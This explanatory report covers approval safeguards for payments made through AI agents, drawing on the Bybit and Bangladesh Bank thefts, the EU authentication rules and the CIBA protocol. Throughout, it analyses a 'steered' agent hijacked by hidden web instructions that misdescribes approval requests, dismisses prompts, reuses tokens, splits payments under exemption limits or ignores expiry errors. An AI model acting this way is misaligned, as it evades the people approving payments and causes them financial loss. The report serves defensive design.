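The call would not have stopped every theft. A dishonest official could have confirmed false orders, and a panel appointed by the Bangladeshi government suspected some insider involvement in the Bangladesh Bank theft, though it gave no details. Recognizing a voice is also weaker evidence now than it was in 2016, because software can imitate a person from a short recording. The caller also has to read out the payee and the amount, because an official who hears only that "today's transfers" need confirming may approve the thieves' orders along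 with the bank's own.

In August 2016, six months after the protocol began, Reuters reported that the two banks had agreed to withdraw it. Two sources said the New York Fed wanted to drop the calls because they delayed genuine payments. A senior official in Dhaka wanted more time to improve the bank's systems before the calls ended. SWIFT had promised stronger security for its clients' software and new tools to flag unusual orders.

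Bangladesh Bank sent fewer than two orders on an average working day, so the number of calls can't have been the main burden. The time difference probably mattered more. In winter, nine to five in New York is eight in the evening to four in the morning in Dhaka, so confirming every routine payment would have meant waking an official or waiting for one. A firm whose agent works overnight would have the same problem if it relied on a single approver. It could reduce the problem by naming approvers in different time zones or by having the agent submit its requests during office hours. Bangladesh Bank could also have limited the calls to payments that differed from its usual pattern, and most of its 285 orders would then not have needed one.

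The Fed did keep one improvement, a 24-hour emergency hotline for its roughly 250 account holders, according to Das and Spicer's source. A client can use it to report a theft on a Saturday, but must first find out about the theft.

### Bybit: several approvers and one false picture

Bybit kept a large store of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, in a multi-signature wallet. Such a wallet releases money only when a set number of its authorized signers have signed the same transaction. Each signer holds a separate key, so neither a thief who steals one key nor a single dishonest employee can move the money.

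On Ethereum, the wallet is usually a small program stored on the blockchain, and it acts as the enforcement point. When someone proposes a transaction, software computes a digest from its details, and each signer's device signs that digest. The program counts the valid signatures and does not execute the transaction if there are too few. The wallet therefore fails closed without anyone having to configure it to.

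On 21 February 2025, Bybit's staff began a routine transfer of ether from this wallet to another of the exchange's wallets. They used the web interface of Safe, the company that made Bybit's wallet software, but attackers had tampered with that interface. The page came from Safe's genuine web address and showed the signers the expected transfer to the expected address. Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive and one of the signers, described this on the day of the theft.

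Their signing devices received a different transaction, which made the wallet run the attackers' code. That code replaced the program that controlled the wallet. Once enough people had signed, the attackers could empty the wallet without further signatures. The FBI put the loss at about $1.5 billion and attributed the theft to North Korea.

Transaction binding worked at Bybit in the narrow, technical sense that the signatures covered exactly the transaction the blockchain executed. The property that failed was the approvers' ability to judge the request, because they based their decision on a different transaction shown on the screen. Binding gives no protection if the attacker supplies a false description before anyone approves.

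Failing closed couldn't have helped either, because it blocks a transaction only when a confirmation is missing, and all the required approvers said yes.

### What the signing devices could display

The signers kept their keys on hardware wallets, small devices with their own screens that sign transactions without revealing the key to the computer. The attackers had not compromised these devices, which received the actual transaction to be signed. In principle, the devices' screens were the independent display that the signers needed.

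In practice, the devices showed the true information in a form that the signers couldn't readily understand, while the computer showed false information in plain language. A hardware wallet can easily show a simple transfer as an amount and an address. But an instruction to a wallet program is encoded data, and a device that can't interpret it can show only the raw data or a digest. People in the industry call approving such a request "blind signing".

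A signer could have worked around this by entering the intended transfer into separate software on another computer and comparing the digest it computed with the one on the device, which would have been different. But this check is slow for a transfer that looks like dozens of earlier ones, and it fails if the second computer takes its data from the same compromised page.

The device should have decoded the transaction and shown what it would do. Even then, the usual approval card with a payee and an amount would not have been enough. The transaction the signers approved changed who controlled the wallet, and the thieves took the ether afterward. A payment card might have shown an amount of zero. A useful warning would have read something like "This replaces the program that controls the wallet".

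Payment systems for agents need the same distinction. If an agent can ask an approver to change a spending limit, register a new approver or replace the payment software, that request should look completely different from a request to pay an invoice. Fixed rules can also make the system depend less on its approvers. For example, a wallet could block any replacement of its own program, or allow it only after a public notice and a delay of several days.

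### Why more signers would not have helped

Requiring several approvers works well against individual mistakes, as long as the mistakes are independent. Suppose three people must approve each request, and each wrongly accepts a bad one 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three accept a bad request only 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

Now suppose that all three rely on one display, and that in 2% of bad requests an attacker has falsified it so well that everybody who relies on it approves. The share of bad requests that gets through is then 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 2.1%. Nearly all of it comes from the shared display. These figures are illustrative, but they make it possible to compare two improvements:

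| Arrangement | Bad requests that get through |
|---|---|
| Three approvers, one shared display | 2.1% |
| Five approvers, one shared display | 2.0% |
| Three approvers, one of whom uses a separate, reliable display | 0.3% |

Adding two more approvers makes almost no difference, because they see the same false display as the first three. Giving one of the original three their own reliable display cuts the share to about a seventh, because that approver still has the usual 90% chance of refusing when the shared display is false.

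The calculation assumes that the approver with the separate display must always sign. Many multi-signature wallets accept any three signatures from a larger group, so a payment can go ahead when somebody is on holiday. With such a wallet, an attacker can get all three signatures from people who use the shared display, without needing the approver who has the separate one.

The display also has to be independent of whatever prepares the request, and putting it on a separate device doesn't guarantee that. The phone card in Kodathala and colleagues' design is independent only if their gateway can be trusted. An attacker who controlled a system that supplied both the card and the digest could send the phone a harmless card with the digest of a harmful payment, much as the tampered web page did at Bybit. The phone can prevent this by receiving the full payment instruction and using it to compose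 the card and compute the digest itself before signing.

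## The European rule that ties a bank approval to one payee and amount

Since 14 September 2019, banks in the European Union have had to protect most online payments with a code that works for only one payee and one amount. The requirement comes from the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), which obliges banks and other payment companies to use "strong customer authentication" when a customer logs in to a payment account online, starts an electronic payment, or does anything else remotely that carries a risk of fraud. The technical rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018). They don't mention AI agents, but they have made transaction binding routine for European bank customers.

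Strong authentication combines at least two independent elements from three categories: knowledge (such as a password), possession (such as a phone) and inherence (such as a fingerprint). The elements produce an authentication code, which the bank accepts only once. The customer doesn't necessarily see or type it. The European Commission's preamble allows the code to be a one-time password, a digital signature or another cryptographic proof.

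Article 4 also requires the bank to block the action, temporarily or permanently, after at most five consecutive failed authentication attempts. The bank must not reveal which element was wrong, and it must warn the customer before making a block permanent. Once a customer has logged in, the session can last no more than five minutes without activity.

A payment that needs a code fails closed, so an attacker who enters wrong codes until the bank blocks the customer can delay payments but can't steal money.

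The limits work less well when an agent is using the session. An agent that clicks something every minute will probably look like an active customer. A customer who gives an agent the banking password and access to text messages may have handed over both authentication elements. If so, the agent can complete the confirmation step itself, and the bank still sees a correctly authenticated payment. Requiring a fingerprint makes this harder, unless the phone accepts a PIN instead.

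### Changing the payee

Article 5 calls transaction binding "dynamic linking". The bank must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and the code must be specific to both. The bank may accept the code only for the amount and payee that the payer originally agreed to, and a change to either makes the code invalid.

Suppose the firm from the first section pays its €4,800 invoice through an ordinary banking app. The phone shows the amount and the supplier's account, which ends in 3071. The payer approves with a fingerprint, which lets the app use a secret key stored on the phone. In simplified form, the app then computes

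code = F(key; payee, amount, payment number)

where F is a function whose result nobody can predict without the key. The bank, which can do the same calculation, repeats it for the instruction it is about to execute. The table uses invented six-digit codes.

| Instruction the bank is about to execute | Code from the payer | Code the bank expects | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| €4,800 to the account ending 3071 | 582914 | 582914 | Paid |
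| €4,800 to the account ending 8846 | 582914 | 137460 | Refused |
| €48,000 to the account ending 3071 | 582914 | 906225 | Refused |
| The first instruction again | 582914 | None, because the payer has already used this code | Refused |

In the second row, malware or a steered agent has changed the payee after the approval, so the attacker can't use the code despite being able to see it.

If the attacker changes the payee before the approval, the phone shows the account ending in 8846 and produces a valid code for it. The payer then has to notice the wrong account. Article 5 therefore also requires banks to protect the authenticity and integrity of the displayed information, which were compromised at Bybit. But even an accurate display may not help much if the payer has to recognize a long account number.

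The rule is looser for two kinds of payment. When a card payment's final amount isn't known yet, as with a hotel deposit, the code covers the amount the payer agrees to have blocked. For a batch of payments, the code has to match the total and the list of payees, but Article 5 doesn't require it to match the amount each payee gets.

That could matter for an agent that pays invoices in batches. Suppose a firm approves €4,800 for a supplier and €200 for a courier. If an attacker swaps the amounts, the total and the payees stay the same, so a code that meets only the minimum requirement is still valid. A bank can prevent this by calculating the code from every line of the batch.

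### Payments that need no code

The 2018 rules let banks skip strong authentication for several kinds of payment. The European Commission justifies most of these exemptions on grounds of low risk or convenience, and banks can always choose not to use them.

| Exemption | Limits | What the payer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Contactless payment in a shop | €50 per payment, plus either a €150 cumulative limit or a limit of five consecutive payments | Protection against small purchases with a stolen card |
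| Unattended transport or parking terminal | No amount set | Any check on that fare or fee |
| Trusted beneficiary | No amount set; adding a payee to the list needs strong authentication | A check on the amount and on whether the payment is due |
| Recurring payment | Same payee and same amount; setting up the series needs strong authentication | A chance to notice that a payment is no longer due |
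| Transfer between the payer's own accounts at one bank | No amount set | Control over which account holds the money |
| Low-value online payment | €30 per payment, plus either a €100 cumulative limit or a limit of five consecutive payments | Protection against small thefts |
| Secure corporate process | No amount set; not available to consumers; authorities must consider it at least as secure | The standard code, in exchange for the firm's own controls |
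| Payment the bank rates as low-risk | Up to €100, €250 or €500, depending on the bank's fraud rate | The payer's own judgement, replaced by the bank's |

The cumulative limits restart each time the customer uses strong authentication. They restrict, but don't fully prevent, an agent splitting a large payment into small ones. For low-value online payments, the limits apply to either the total or the number of previous payments. Read literally, the €100 limit still allows a €30 payment when the earlier ones total exactly €100, which brings the total to €130. The alternative limit of five previous payments allows a sixth, so the total can reach €180. A steered agent could take that much without the customer seeing a request, but it couldn't empty the account this way.

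The trusted-beneficiary exemption has no such ceiling. If the €4,800 supplier is on the list and the agent misreads the invoice as €480,000, the bank can pay it without asking anyone. The exemption protects against unknown payees, so it suits a firm worried about theft better than one worried about its agent getting amounts wrong. The amount of a recurring payment can't change, but payments can continue under the original approval after the firm cancels the service.

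To use the low-risk exemption, a bank has to keep its fraud rate for that type of payment at or below a reference rate.

| Largest payment without a code | Maximum fraud rate, online card payments | Maximum fraud rate, online credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The bank also has to check each payment for warning signs, including unusual spending, an unfamiliar device, malware and a high-risk payee location. If its fraud rate is too high for two consecutive quarters, it loses the exemption until the rate comes back down. This gives banks a reason to measure how well their automatic decisions work. But a steered agent working from the customer's usual computer would produce fewer of these signs, because the device and its location would be familiar to the bank.

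Larger firms may not encounter the standard code, because many send payments through dedicated corporate systems. According to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025), most credit transfers made without strong authentication go through these systems or are own-account transfers, payments to trusted beneficiaries or recurring payments. Fraud under these secure corporate protocols was extremely low in every country. That supports the exemption for existing systems, but it isn't evidence about systems in which an AI agent prepares the payments.

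### When one phone does everything

The European rule lets a customer start and approve a payment on the same phone, and many people do. But under Article 9, a breach of one authentication element must not make the others unreliable.

If one phone or tablet does both jobs, the bank has to provide separate secure environments within the device's software. It also needs ways to detect changes to the software or the device and to limit any resulting damage. These measures are meant to keep malware that steals a password from also reaching the key that produces the code.

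This condition is weaker than requiring an out-of-band channel in the sense used here. An agent that can operate the phone's screen might start a payment, then open and read the approval request. The request would still need the fingerprint, so the agent couldn't necessarily approve it, but it could dismiss the request before the owner saw it or explain it misleadingly. When a firm runs its agent on a separate server, however, the approver's phone can be a real second channel even if it holds only one banking app.

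### Codes sent by text message

The US standard from NIST, described in the first section, has more detailed conditions for the second channel. It was written for logins, so it doesn't bind a code to a payee or an amount, but its limits on the code are useful for comparison because Article 4 of the European rule sets no expiry time. Under NIST's standard, a person has to complete the authentication within ten minutes. A code needs at least six random digits, works only once, and ideally stays hidden while the phone is locked. Asking for a new code doesn't reset the count of failed attempts.

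A ten-minute limit is reasonable for a login, where the person is waiting, but a request to approve an agent's payment would often expire before the approver finished a meeting. A longer limit makes approval easier to obtain but leaves more time for circumstances to change.

Another reason NIST bans email is that attackers could intercept messages at mail servers or reroute them. It still allows text messages and phone calls, but as a "restricted" method. An organization that uses them has to offer an alternative, and should look for warning signs such as a recent SIM change or a number moved to another phone company. NIST treats changing the registered number as registering a new authenticator, which matters because a thief who can change the number doesn't need to steal the phone.

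According to NIST's *Change Log*, the new version of the standard no longer prohibits internet phone numbers. Messages to such a number can arrive in a program on the user's computer, where an agent might read them. NIST's general condition that a device must not leak information between channels would still apply, but an organization that knows only the phone number can't easily check whether a device meets it.

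Two series of thefts show how text messages can fail. Both happened before the European rule took effect.

In the Eurograbber thefts of 2012, malware infected a customer's computer and displayed a fake security notice when the customer visited their bank's website. The notice asked for their mobile number, and the thieves then sent a link that installed more malware on the phone. At the customer's next login, the malware on the computer ordered a transfer. The bank texted a code to the phone, where the other malware intercepted it and passed it on to complete the transfer. The security companies Check Point and Versafe estimated that the thieves took about €36 million from more than 30,000 customers in Italy, Germany, Spain and the Netherlands.

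The thieves controlled both devices. The customer had installed the phone malware after a prompt on the infected computer, so the thieves used the first channel to get into the second. An agent that can send its owner links could compromise the owner's second device in the same way.

In the 2017 thefts in Germany, attackers who already had customers' banking passwords exploited SS7, the system phone companies use to route calls and texts between networks. They redirected the banks' text messages to phones they controlled, so they didn't need to put malware on the customers' phones. The mobile operator O2-Telefónica confirmed that this had happened to some of its customers.

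In both cases, the safeguard failed because the channel was no longer independent. Dynamic linking wouldn't have helped, because the thieves ordered a payment to their own account and received the code for exactly that payment, so the payee and amount would have matched. Failing closed wouldn't have helped either, since the bank received a valid code. Both are examples of the case represented by c in the formula from the first section.

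A banking app that creates the code on the phone would have stopped the German thefts, because there would have been no code to redirect. It would have made Eurograbber harder, but malware on the phone might still have attacked the app itself. The European Payments Council has found that criminals increasingly combine social engineering, mobile malware and the misuse of legitimate authentication, according to The Paypers' *EPC 2026 fraud report*.

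### What the fraud figures can show

The newest joint report from the European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank covers 2022 to 2024. According to the EBA's press release for it, *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025), payment fraud in the European Economic Area (EEA) rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024 but stayed at around 0.002% of the value of all payments.

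The comparison with and without strong authentication depends on the type of payment:

| Type of payment | Finding |
|---|---|
| Card payments | Generally less fraud with strong authentication |
| Card payments to recipients outside the EEA | Fraud 17 times as high as for recipients inside it |
| Credit transfers | A less clear effect; fraud rates can be higher with strong authentication |

The last finding comes from Payment Expert's *Credit transfer fraud losses hit 2.5bn* (2025). According to the article, the report's likely explanation is that banks use strong authentication more consistently for riskier or larger payments, so the two groups already differed.

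A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose customers make €100 million of routine transfers and €100 million of risky ones. Without codes, fraud would total €1,000 in the first group and €50,000 in the second. The bank requires codes only for the second group, where the codes prevent 80% of the fraud and leave €10,000. The fraud rate is now 0.01% with a code and 0.001% without one. Strong authentication looks ten times worse, although it prevented €40,000 of fraud.

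The law doesn't require strong authentication for card payments to recipients outside the EEA, and sellers there often don't use it, which probably explains part of the 17-fold difference. But those sellers also differ in other ways, and thieves can move to payments that lack the check. If two groups of payments each had €10 million of fraud and the rule pushed €5 million from the first to the second, the second would have three times as much fraud as the first, even though the total would still be €20 million.

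The EBA concludes that the requirement has helped to reduce fraud, which is plausible, especially for cards. But the fraud rates don't measure the size of the effect. To measure it, banks would have to compare similar payments that differed only in whether the customer needed a code, and a bank is unlikely to leave a random group of customers unprotected. Even that comparison wouldn't separate the effect of dynamic linking from the effect of the second factor.

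The EBA reports that fraudsters increasingly manipulate customers into authenticating fraudulent payments themselves. For example, a caller may pretend to work for the customer's bank and say the money has to go to a "safe" account. The code can't prevent this fraud, because the customer sees the true amount and payee and still approves the payment.

Manipulation of the payer accounted for 70% of credit-transfer fraud cases in Cyprus in the second half of 2025, according to central bank figures reported in Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus payment fraud losses rise to €3.7m* (2026). The other 30% were unauthorized payments, such as those made with stolen credentials. These are shares of cases, not of money, and Cyprus is too small to represent Europe.

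The share also doesn't measure how likely a payer is to approve a bad request, because it counts only frauds that succeeded and leaves out customers who read the screen and refused. A better code could raise the share to 100% by eliminating every other kind of fraud, even if payers were no easier to deceive.

According to the European Banking Authority (EBA), customers bore about 85% of credit-transfer fraud losses in 2024. The EBA names scams that trick the payer as the main reason the share was so high, but the figure doesn't measure how many payers were tricked.

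The value of credit-transfer fraud in the euro area was about 15% higher in the second half of 2025 than a year earlier, according to Cyprus Mail, while card fraud fell slightly. Customers often approve the fraudulent transfers themselves, so adding another factor to the login would do little to stop them.

### The next regulation, and payments by agents

The European Union is replacing PSD2 with a third directive and a directly applicable Payment Services Regulation. *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that the European Parliament's economic affairs committee approved the agreed text by 45 votes to two, and that the full Parliament was due to vote on 14 December 2026. Most of the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, probably between November 2028 and January 2029.

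Several of its measures help the payer judge a request. Banks will have to compare the payee's name with the account number for all credit transfers. Euro-area banks have had to offer this check for euro transfers since October 2025. The check would warn a firm if the account on a supplier's invoice belonged to someone else. The extension to all transfers takes effect after 27 months, later than the other rules.

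According to Mondaq's *PSD3 And PSR*, banks will also need to be able to delay suspicious payments and let customers set their own limits. Both could be useful for agents. A limit that the bank enforces doesn't depend on the agent keeping track of it or reporting truthfully, provided the agent can't change it. A delay gives a customer who approved too quickly time to reconsider.

The regulation also shifts some losses to banks. A consumer deceived by someone impersonating their own bank can get a full refund after promptly notifying the bank and reporting the fraud to the police. According to Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026), consumers lose this right if the bank proves they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The refund doesn't cover investment or romance scams. It may not cover losses caused by a shopping agent that obeyed an instruction hidden on a web page either, since nobody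 impersonated the bank or deceived the consumer directly.

The existing rules are already difficult to apply to such an agent. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* asks whether the bank is authenticating the consumer or the authority that the consumer has delegated. It suggests three ways to comply. The customer could complete strong authentication once, when setting up the agent, or list certain shops as trusted beneficiaries. Alternatively, the agent could use a token, a substitute credential derived from an earlier authentication. The article doesn't treat any of these as automatically sufficient, and argues that the arrangement has to satisfy the requirements in substance as well as form.

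Dynamic linking makes the first two difficult because the code must be specific to a payee and an amount, and at setup the customer usually doesn't know what the agent will buy, from whom, or at what price. The trusted-beneficiary exemption avoids the problem by removing the need for a code with each payment, but it also removes the limit on the amount. Asking the customer to approve each purchase would preserve the link, but it would remove much of the convenience that the agent was supposed to provide.

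Official statements on the subject have been cautious. The Solicitors Journal article cites the UK Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, as saying that AI agents already influence how some consumers shop. The article found no specific guidance at the time on liability for payments the agents make. Biometric Update's *EU can rein in AI agents with EUDI Wallets and business wallets* describes proposals from WE BUILD, a consortium testing the EU's digital identity wallets. Its members include EU governments and companies, but it isn't a regulator.

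WE BUILD calls for agents to carry cryptographic proof of whom they represent and to verify that a merchant is genuine, and it recommends pilots before new regulation. The proof would help a bank tell a customer's agent from an impostor. It wouldn't show whether the agent was steered, because a steered agent carries the same credentials as one that wasn't.

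## How an approval request reaches a person and expires: the CIBA protocol

The European rule specifies what a bank's code must cover, but it mostly concerns customers who are already using the bank's app or website. An agent may need an answer when its owner has no session open. Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) lets software start the approval exchange. It is a standard from the OpenID Foundation, an industry body that publishes login protocols. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) gives a call centre, a bank teller and a shop payment terminal as examples, but an agent can use the same messages.

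CIBA builds on OAuth, a framework that lets one program act on a person's account at another service without having the person's password. The program that wants permission is called the client. An authorization server identifies the person, asks for consent and issues an access token, a string of characters that the client presents to the service it wants to use. In CIBA, the person answers the request on a separate device, usually a phone, and doesn't have to control the device that needs the permission, such as a petrol pump.

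### One payment, message by message

Suppose the firm's agent wants to pay the €4,800 invoice and the firm gives its approver an hour to answer.

1. The client sends a request directly to the authorization server, bypassing the approver's browser. It proves its own identity, states what access it wants and identifies the approver by exactly one hint, such as a phone number. It may add a short message and ask for a particular expiry time, though the server can set a different one.
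2. The server checks the request and immediately returns a request identifier, the number of seconds until it expires and the minimum wait between the client's queries. Here, the last two might be 3,600 and 5. The identifier has to be random enough that nobody can guess it. This reply only acknowledges the request.
3. The server sends a prompt to the approver's phone. The approver authenticates, perhaps with a fingerprint, and decides.
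4. Until the approver decides, a client that asks for the result gets the error "authorization_pending". If it asks too often, it may get "slow_down" and must then wait at least five seconds longer between queries.
5. If the approver says yes, the next query returns an access token and the identifier stops working. A refusal returns "access_denied". If the hour runs out first, the client gets "expired_token" and has to make a new request.
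6. The client presents the token to the payment service, which pays the supplier. CIBA doesn't cover this step.

CIBA doesn't specify which of the firm's programs should be the client. If the agent's software is the client, a steered agent can use the token. Making the firm's payment gateway the client is safer because the token never enters the agent's environment. The agent submits an instruction to the gateway, which then requests the approver's confirmation.

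A malicious client that knows an approver's phone number could repeatedly send prompts to that phone. CIBA's optional defence is a user code, a secret that the person gives the client for each request and that the client must not store. This suits a call centre, where the customer is on the line. An agent working unattended has nobody to ask for the code, and an agent with the code in its chat history could reuse it. A limit on requests per hour would protect the approver better.

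### Poll, ping and push

The client can receive the result in three ways, and it has to choose one when it registers with the server.

| Mode | When the approver answers | When nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Poll | The client's next query returns the token or the refusal | The first query after the deadline returns an expiry error |
| Ping | The server sends the client the request identifier, and the client collects the result | The server doesn't have to send anything |
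| Push | The server sends the client the token itself, or an error | The server may send an expiry error but doesn't have to |

A client that polls every five seconds for an hour sends 720 queries about one invoice. The server can reduce this to about 120 by holding each query open for up to 30 seconds, and ping mode replaces the queries with a single notification. In ping and push modes, the client has to track the deadline itself, because it may receive no message when a request expires.

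Ping mode is probably the better choice for payments. The client has to authenticate to collect the token, so a thief who intercepts the notification gets only an identifier. In push mode, the token itself goes to a web address the client registered earlier, and anyone who can divert that message gets the token. Fernandez and colleagues advise protecting the address and consider tokens that work only with the client's cryptographic key.

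### Silence produces no token

In all three modes, the server issues a token only after the approver has authenticated and authorized the request. If the prompt is lost, blocked or unanswered, the server issues no token, however long the client waits. In this respect, CIBA fails closed without special configuration.

But the authorization server doesn't control the money, and an agent with a spare credential could ignore the expiry error and pay anyway. A programmer could cause the same failure by catching the error so that the job continues instead of crashing. The whole system fails closed only if the payment service refuses every instruction without a valid token.

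Auth0's *Secure “Human in the Loop” Interactions for AI Agents* recommends CIBA, which Auth0 supports in its own products, for agents. In the last of the six steps it describes, the agent executes the action only if the user has authorized it. A steered agent could skip that check if nothing outside the agent enforced it. A firm can test whether its payment service enforces the check by submitting one payment without a token, one with an expired token and one with a token for a different payment. The service should refuse all three.

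### Who writes what the approver reads

In CIBA, the client supplies a short text called the binding message, which was originally meant to help a person match two screens. For example, a shop terminal and the customer's phone might both show the code "W4SCT", so the customer can tell that the prompt on the phone is for that purchase. When an agent works alone, there is often no other screen to compare with the phone, so developers may use the message to describe the action instead.

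In Auth0's sample code, the agent's application composes a question such as "Do you want to call example?" and adds a value from the planned action. But the application requests a general permission to trade. Even if the approver reads an accurate description of one trade, the permission doesn't specify that trade. A client can sign its request, which proves who wrote the message but not that the message is true.

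*OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396), by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, adds structured fields for the missing details to an OAuth request and explicitly allows them in CIBA requests. For the €4,800 invoice, these would include the amount, the currency, the supplier's name and account number, and a payment reference. The authorization server uses the fields to ask for consent and makes the approved version available to the payment service. If the agent then submits a payment to a different account, the payment service can detect that the approval doesn't cover it. This provides the basis for the kind of link between code and payment that European banks already have to make.

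The standard lets each organization decide how to present the fields on the phone, so a poorly designed app could still show only "Approve payment?" Gervais argues in *What proof of human presence must mean* that the screen should take its critical details from the data that the executing service enforces, as Kodathala and colleagues' gateway does.

A phone that shows the payment fields exactly as the agent wrote them can still mislead the approver, because a steered agent can combine the real supplier's name with the attacker's account number. The server should therefore look up the account holder's name independently or take the account number from the firm's own supplier list. The payment reference also needs care because it is free text, where an attacker could write "urgent, already agreed with the director".

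A payment service may also receive a token that is valid but too vague, such as one that permits payments without naming a payee. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), an internet standards proposal by an author at Raiffeisen Bank International, would standardize an error for this case and ways for the client to correct its request. Services that might otherwise accept the vague token to avoid breaking existing software could then refuse it more easily.

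### Authority that works once

In CIBA, the request identifier works only once, but the access token it produces may work repeatedly, so a token that specifies the right payment can still allow it too many times. The CIBA specification's example token lasts 120 seconds, and the one in Lodderstedt and colleagues' standard lasts an hour. Both come with a refresh token, which can obtain new access tokens without another prompt. If the payment service checks only the payee and amount, an agent could pay the same €4,800 invoice several times under one approval.

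*A Signed Instruction Is Not Settlement* (Das, 2026) proposes a single-use authority that the enforcement point checks immediately before it moves the money. The example is a €150.00 instant transfer to a vendor. A protected service checks the instruction against the firm's rules, computes a digest of the amount, currency, payee, payment network and purpose, and issues an authority for that digest. The authority lasts ten seconds and names the one system that may use it. That system recomputes the digest from the live instruction and pays only if everything matches. It uses up the authority in the same step.

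This separates two time limits that are easy to confuse. The approver might have an hour to answer, but the authority an approval grants needs to last only long enough for a computer to make the payment.

The draft also covers a crash between using up the authority and making the payment. If the system pays first and crashes before recording it, a retry makes a second payment. Das recommends writing "consumed and pending" to a durable record, then paying, then writing "posted". After a restart, the system reads the record before doing anything else. A record that still says "pending" doesn't show whether the money moved, so the system has to check with the payment provider.

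He also includes version numbers for the firm's rules and risk lists in each authority. If the firm adds a payee to its blocked list after the approval but before the payment, the version number changes and the unused authority stops working. Checking only that the payee and amount match would miss that change.

Das's draft says "Timeout MUST NOT post", so the system holds or denies the payment if the checking service doesn't respond. The draft deserves some caution because Das is an independent inventor with an international patent application covering the concepts, and the draft expires on 28 February 2027 unless he updates it. He estimates that the checks add 1 to 10 milliseconds to a routine payment, but he presents this as a target and reports no test. The case for single-use approvals doesn't depend on his draft, since Kodathala and colleagues' experiments had already shown what happens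 to approvals without that protection.

### Proving that a person answered

CIBA lets the server choose how to authenticate the approver. The Human Approval and Presence Specification (HAPS) covers the evidence this authentication produces. iProov, a company that sells face verification, published HAPS on 17 September 2026 and called it experimental. The specification is on GitHub under an open-source licence, with test data and a partial reference implementation.

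On 22 October, iProov launched what it called the first service to comply with HAPS. The service shows a named approver the exact action and checks that a live person is present. It then issues a signed credential that works once and only for that action, so the payment is blocked if its amount or destination changes. The service works with agentgateway, which controls agents' access to tools, and with Cerbos, which decides when a policy requires approval.

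HAPS is therefore one company's published specification, backed by a commercial service, not an established standard like CIBA. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that at the Authenticate 2026 conference, iProov was still inviting others to adopt it. HAPS doesn't require face verification, so organizations can use it with other forms of proof.

iProov's chief executive argues that agents can't impersonate an approver because they "will never have faces". But Gervais points out that without a trustworthy camera and fresh evidence of participation, an attacker could replay or inject a matching image. He also notes that proof of a living person's participation doesn't establish that the person meant to approve this particular action. The signers at Bybit would have passed a face check, since they were the right people and were really there.

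### How long to wait

The right time limit depends on how quickly people answer. Suppose reply times follow an exponential distribution with a median of 20 minutes. In this model, an approver who hasn't answered yet is always equally likely to answer in the next minute, however long the request has been waiting. The share of replies that arrive within t minutes is

1 − 2^(−t/20)

| Time limit | Replies that arrive in time |
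|---|---|
| 2 minutes, as in CIBA's example | 6.7% |
| 10 minutes | 29% |
| 20 minutes | 50% |
| 60 minutes | 87.5% |
| 120 minutes | 98.4% |

If requests expired after ten minutes, as NIST requires for login codes, 71% of legitimate requests would lapse. Extending the limit to an hour would prevent most of those lapses, and a second hour would reduce the share that lapse by only about 11 more percentage points.

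Real approvers reply less regularly than this, since they sleep and take flights. (The next section has observed reply times.) A longer limit helps little when the approver is unreachable. If that happens 20% of the time and the approver otherwise follows the same curve, 70% of replies arrive within a one-hour limit and 79% within a two-hour limit.

### Cancel, hold, escalate or retry

The simplest policy is to cancel a request when its time limit passes, so that a later payment needs a new request with current information. This keeps old approval requests from accumulating, but somebody has to notice that the invoice is still unpaid.

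A system can also hold the payment until somebody answers, which still fails closed because no money moves in the meantime. Cloudflare's *human in the loop* documentation describes an approval step that can wait for months without keeping the agent running. That may suit an expense claim, but an approver who clears a three-month backlog could easily approve an invoice that the firm has since paid another way. A safer version keeps the unpaid invoice on a list but lets the approval request expire. When the approver returns, the system checks the invoice again and sends a new request.

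AWS recommends escalating to a second person, but how much this helps depends on why the first hasn't answered. In the simple exponential model, waiting an hour for one approver and then an hour for a second gets an answer to 98.4% of requests, the same as waiting two hours for the first. If each approver is independently unreachable 20% of the time, escalating gets an answer to 91% of requests, compared with 79% for waiting on the first. Asking both at once would reach 91% within an hour, but both would then receive every request.

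Escalating to a second approver is slightly awkward in CIBA because each request identifies one person. The client must send a second request with its own identifier, and CIBA defines no message for withdrawing the first. If both people approve, the client can obtain two tokens for one invoice. The enforcement point must therefore link both requests to the same payment. It should also treat the first answer as final, including a refusal, so that an agent refused by one approver cannot then get approval from the other.

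The fourth policy is to ask the same person again. One reminder is reasonable, but repeated requests help an attacker. If each prompt has an independent 10% chance of a careless approval, the chance of at least one in five prompts is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). The figure could be lower if the approver becomes suspicious, or higher if they get tired of the prompts. A firm can allow one reminder per invoice and require a person to restart the request after that. CIBA's "slow_down" error doesn't prevent repeated prompts, because it only limits how often the client queries the server.

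### Late approvals, duplicates and changes

If an approver taps "yes" after 61 minutes, the request has already expired. The server should reject the answer, and the phone should show that the firm has not made the payment. If the phone showed only "Approved", the approver could think the supplier has the money.

An approval given just before the deadline can also fail. Suppose the approver answers two seconds before the identifier expires, and the client's next query comes three seconds after it expires. CIBA specifies an error for a client that presents an expired identifier, so the client gets no token despite the approval. No money moves, but somebody has to start the request again. The firm can avoid this by closing the phone prompt a little before the identifier expires.

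Duplicate requests often occur because the client doesn't receive an acknowledgment and sends the request again. The approver sees two identical prompts and may approve both, thinking the second is a reminder. Many payment services catch duplicates with an idempotency key, a label that the client attaches to each payment so that the service can recognize a repeat. Das argues that this is not enough if the client chooses the key, because a steered agent can attach a new key to the same payment. He wants the enforcement point to recognize payments by the digest of their contents. The digest needs to include the invoice number so that the system can tell a duplicate from a second genuine invoice for the same amount.

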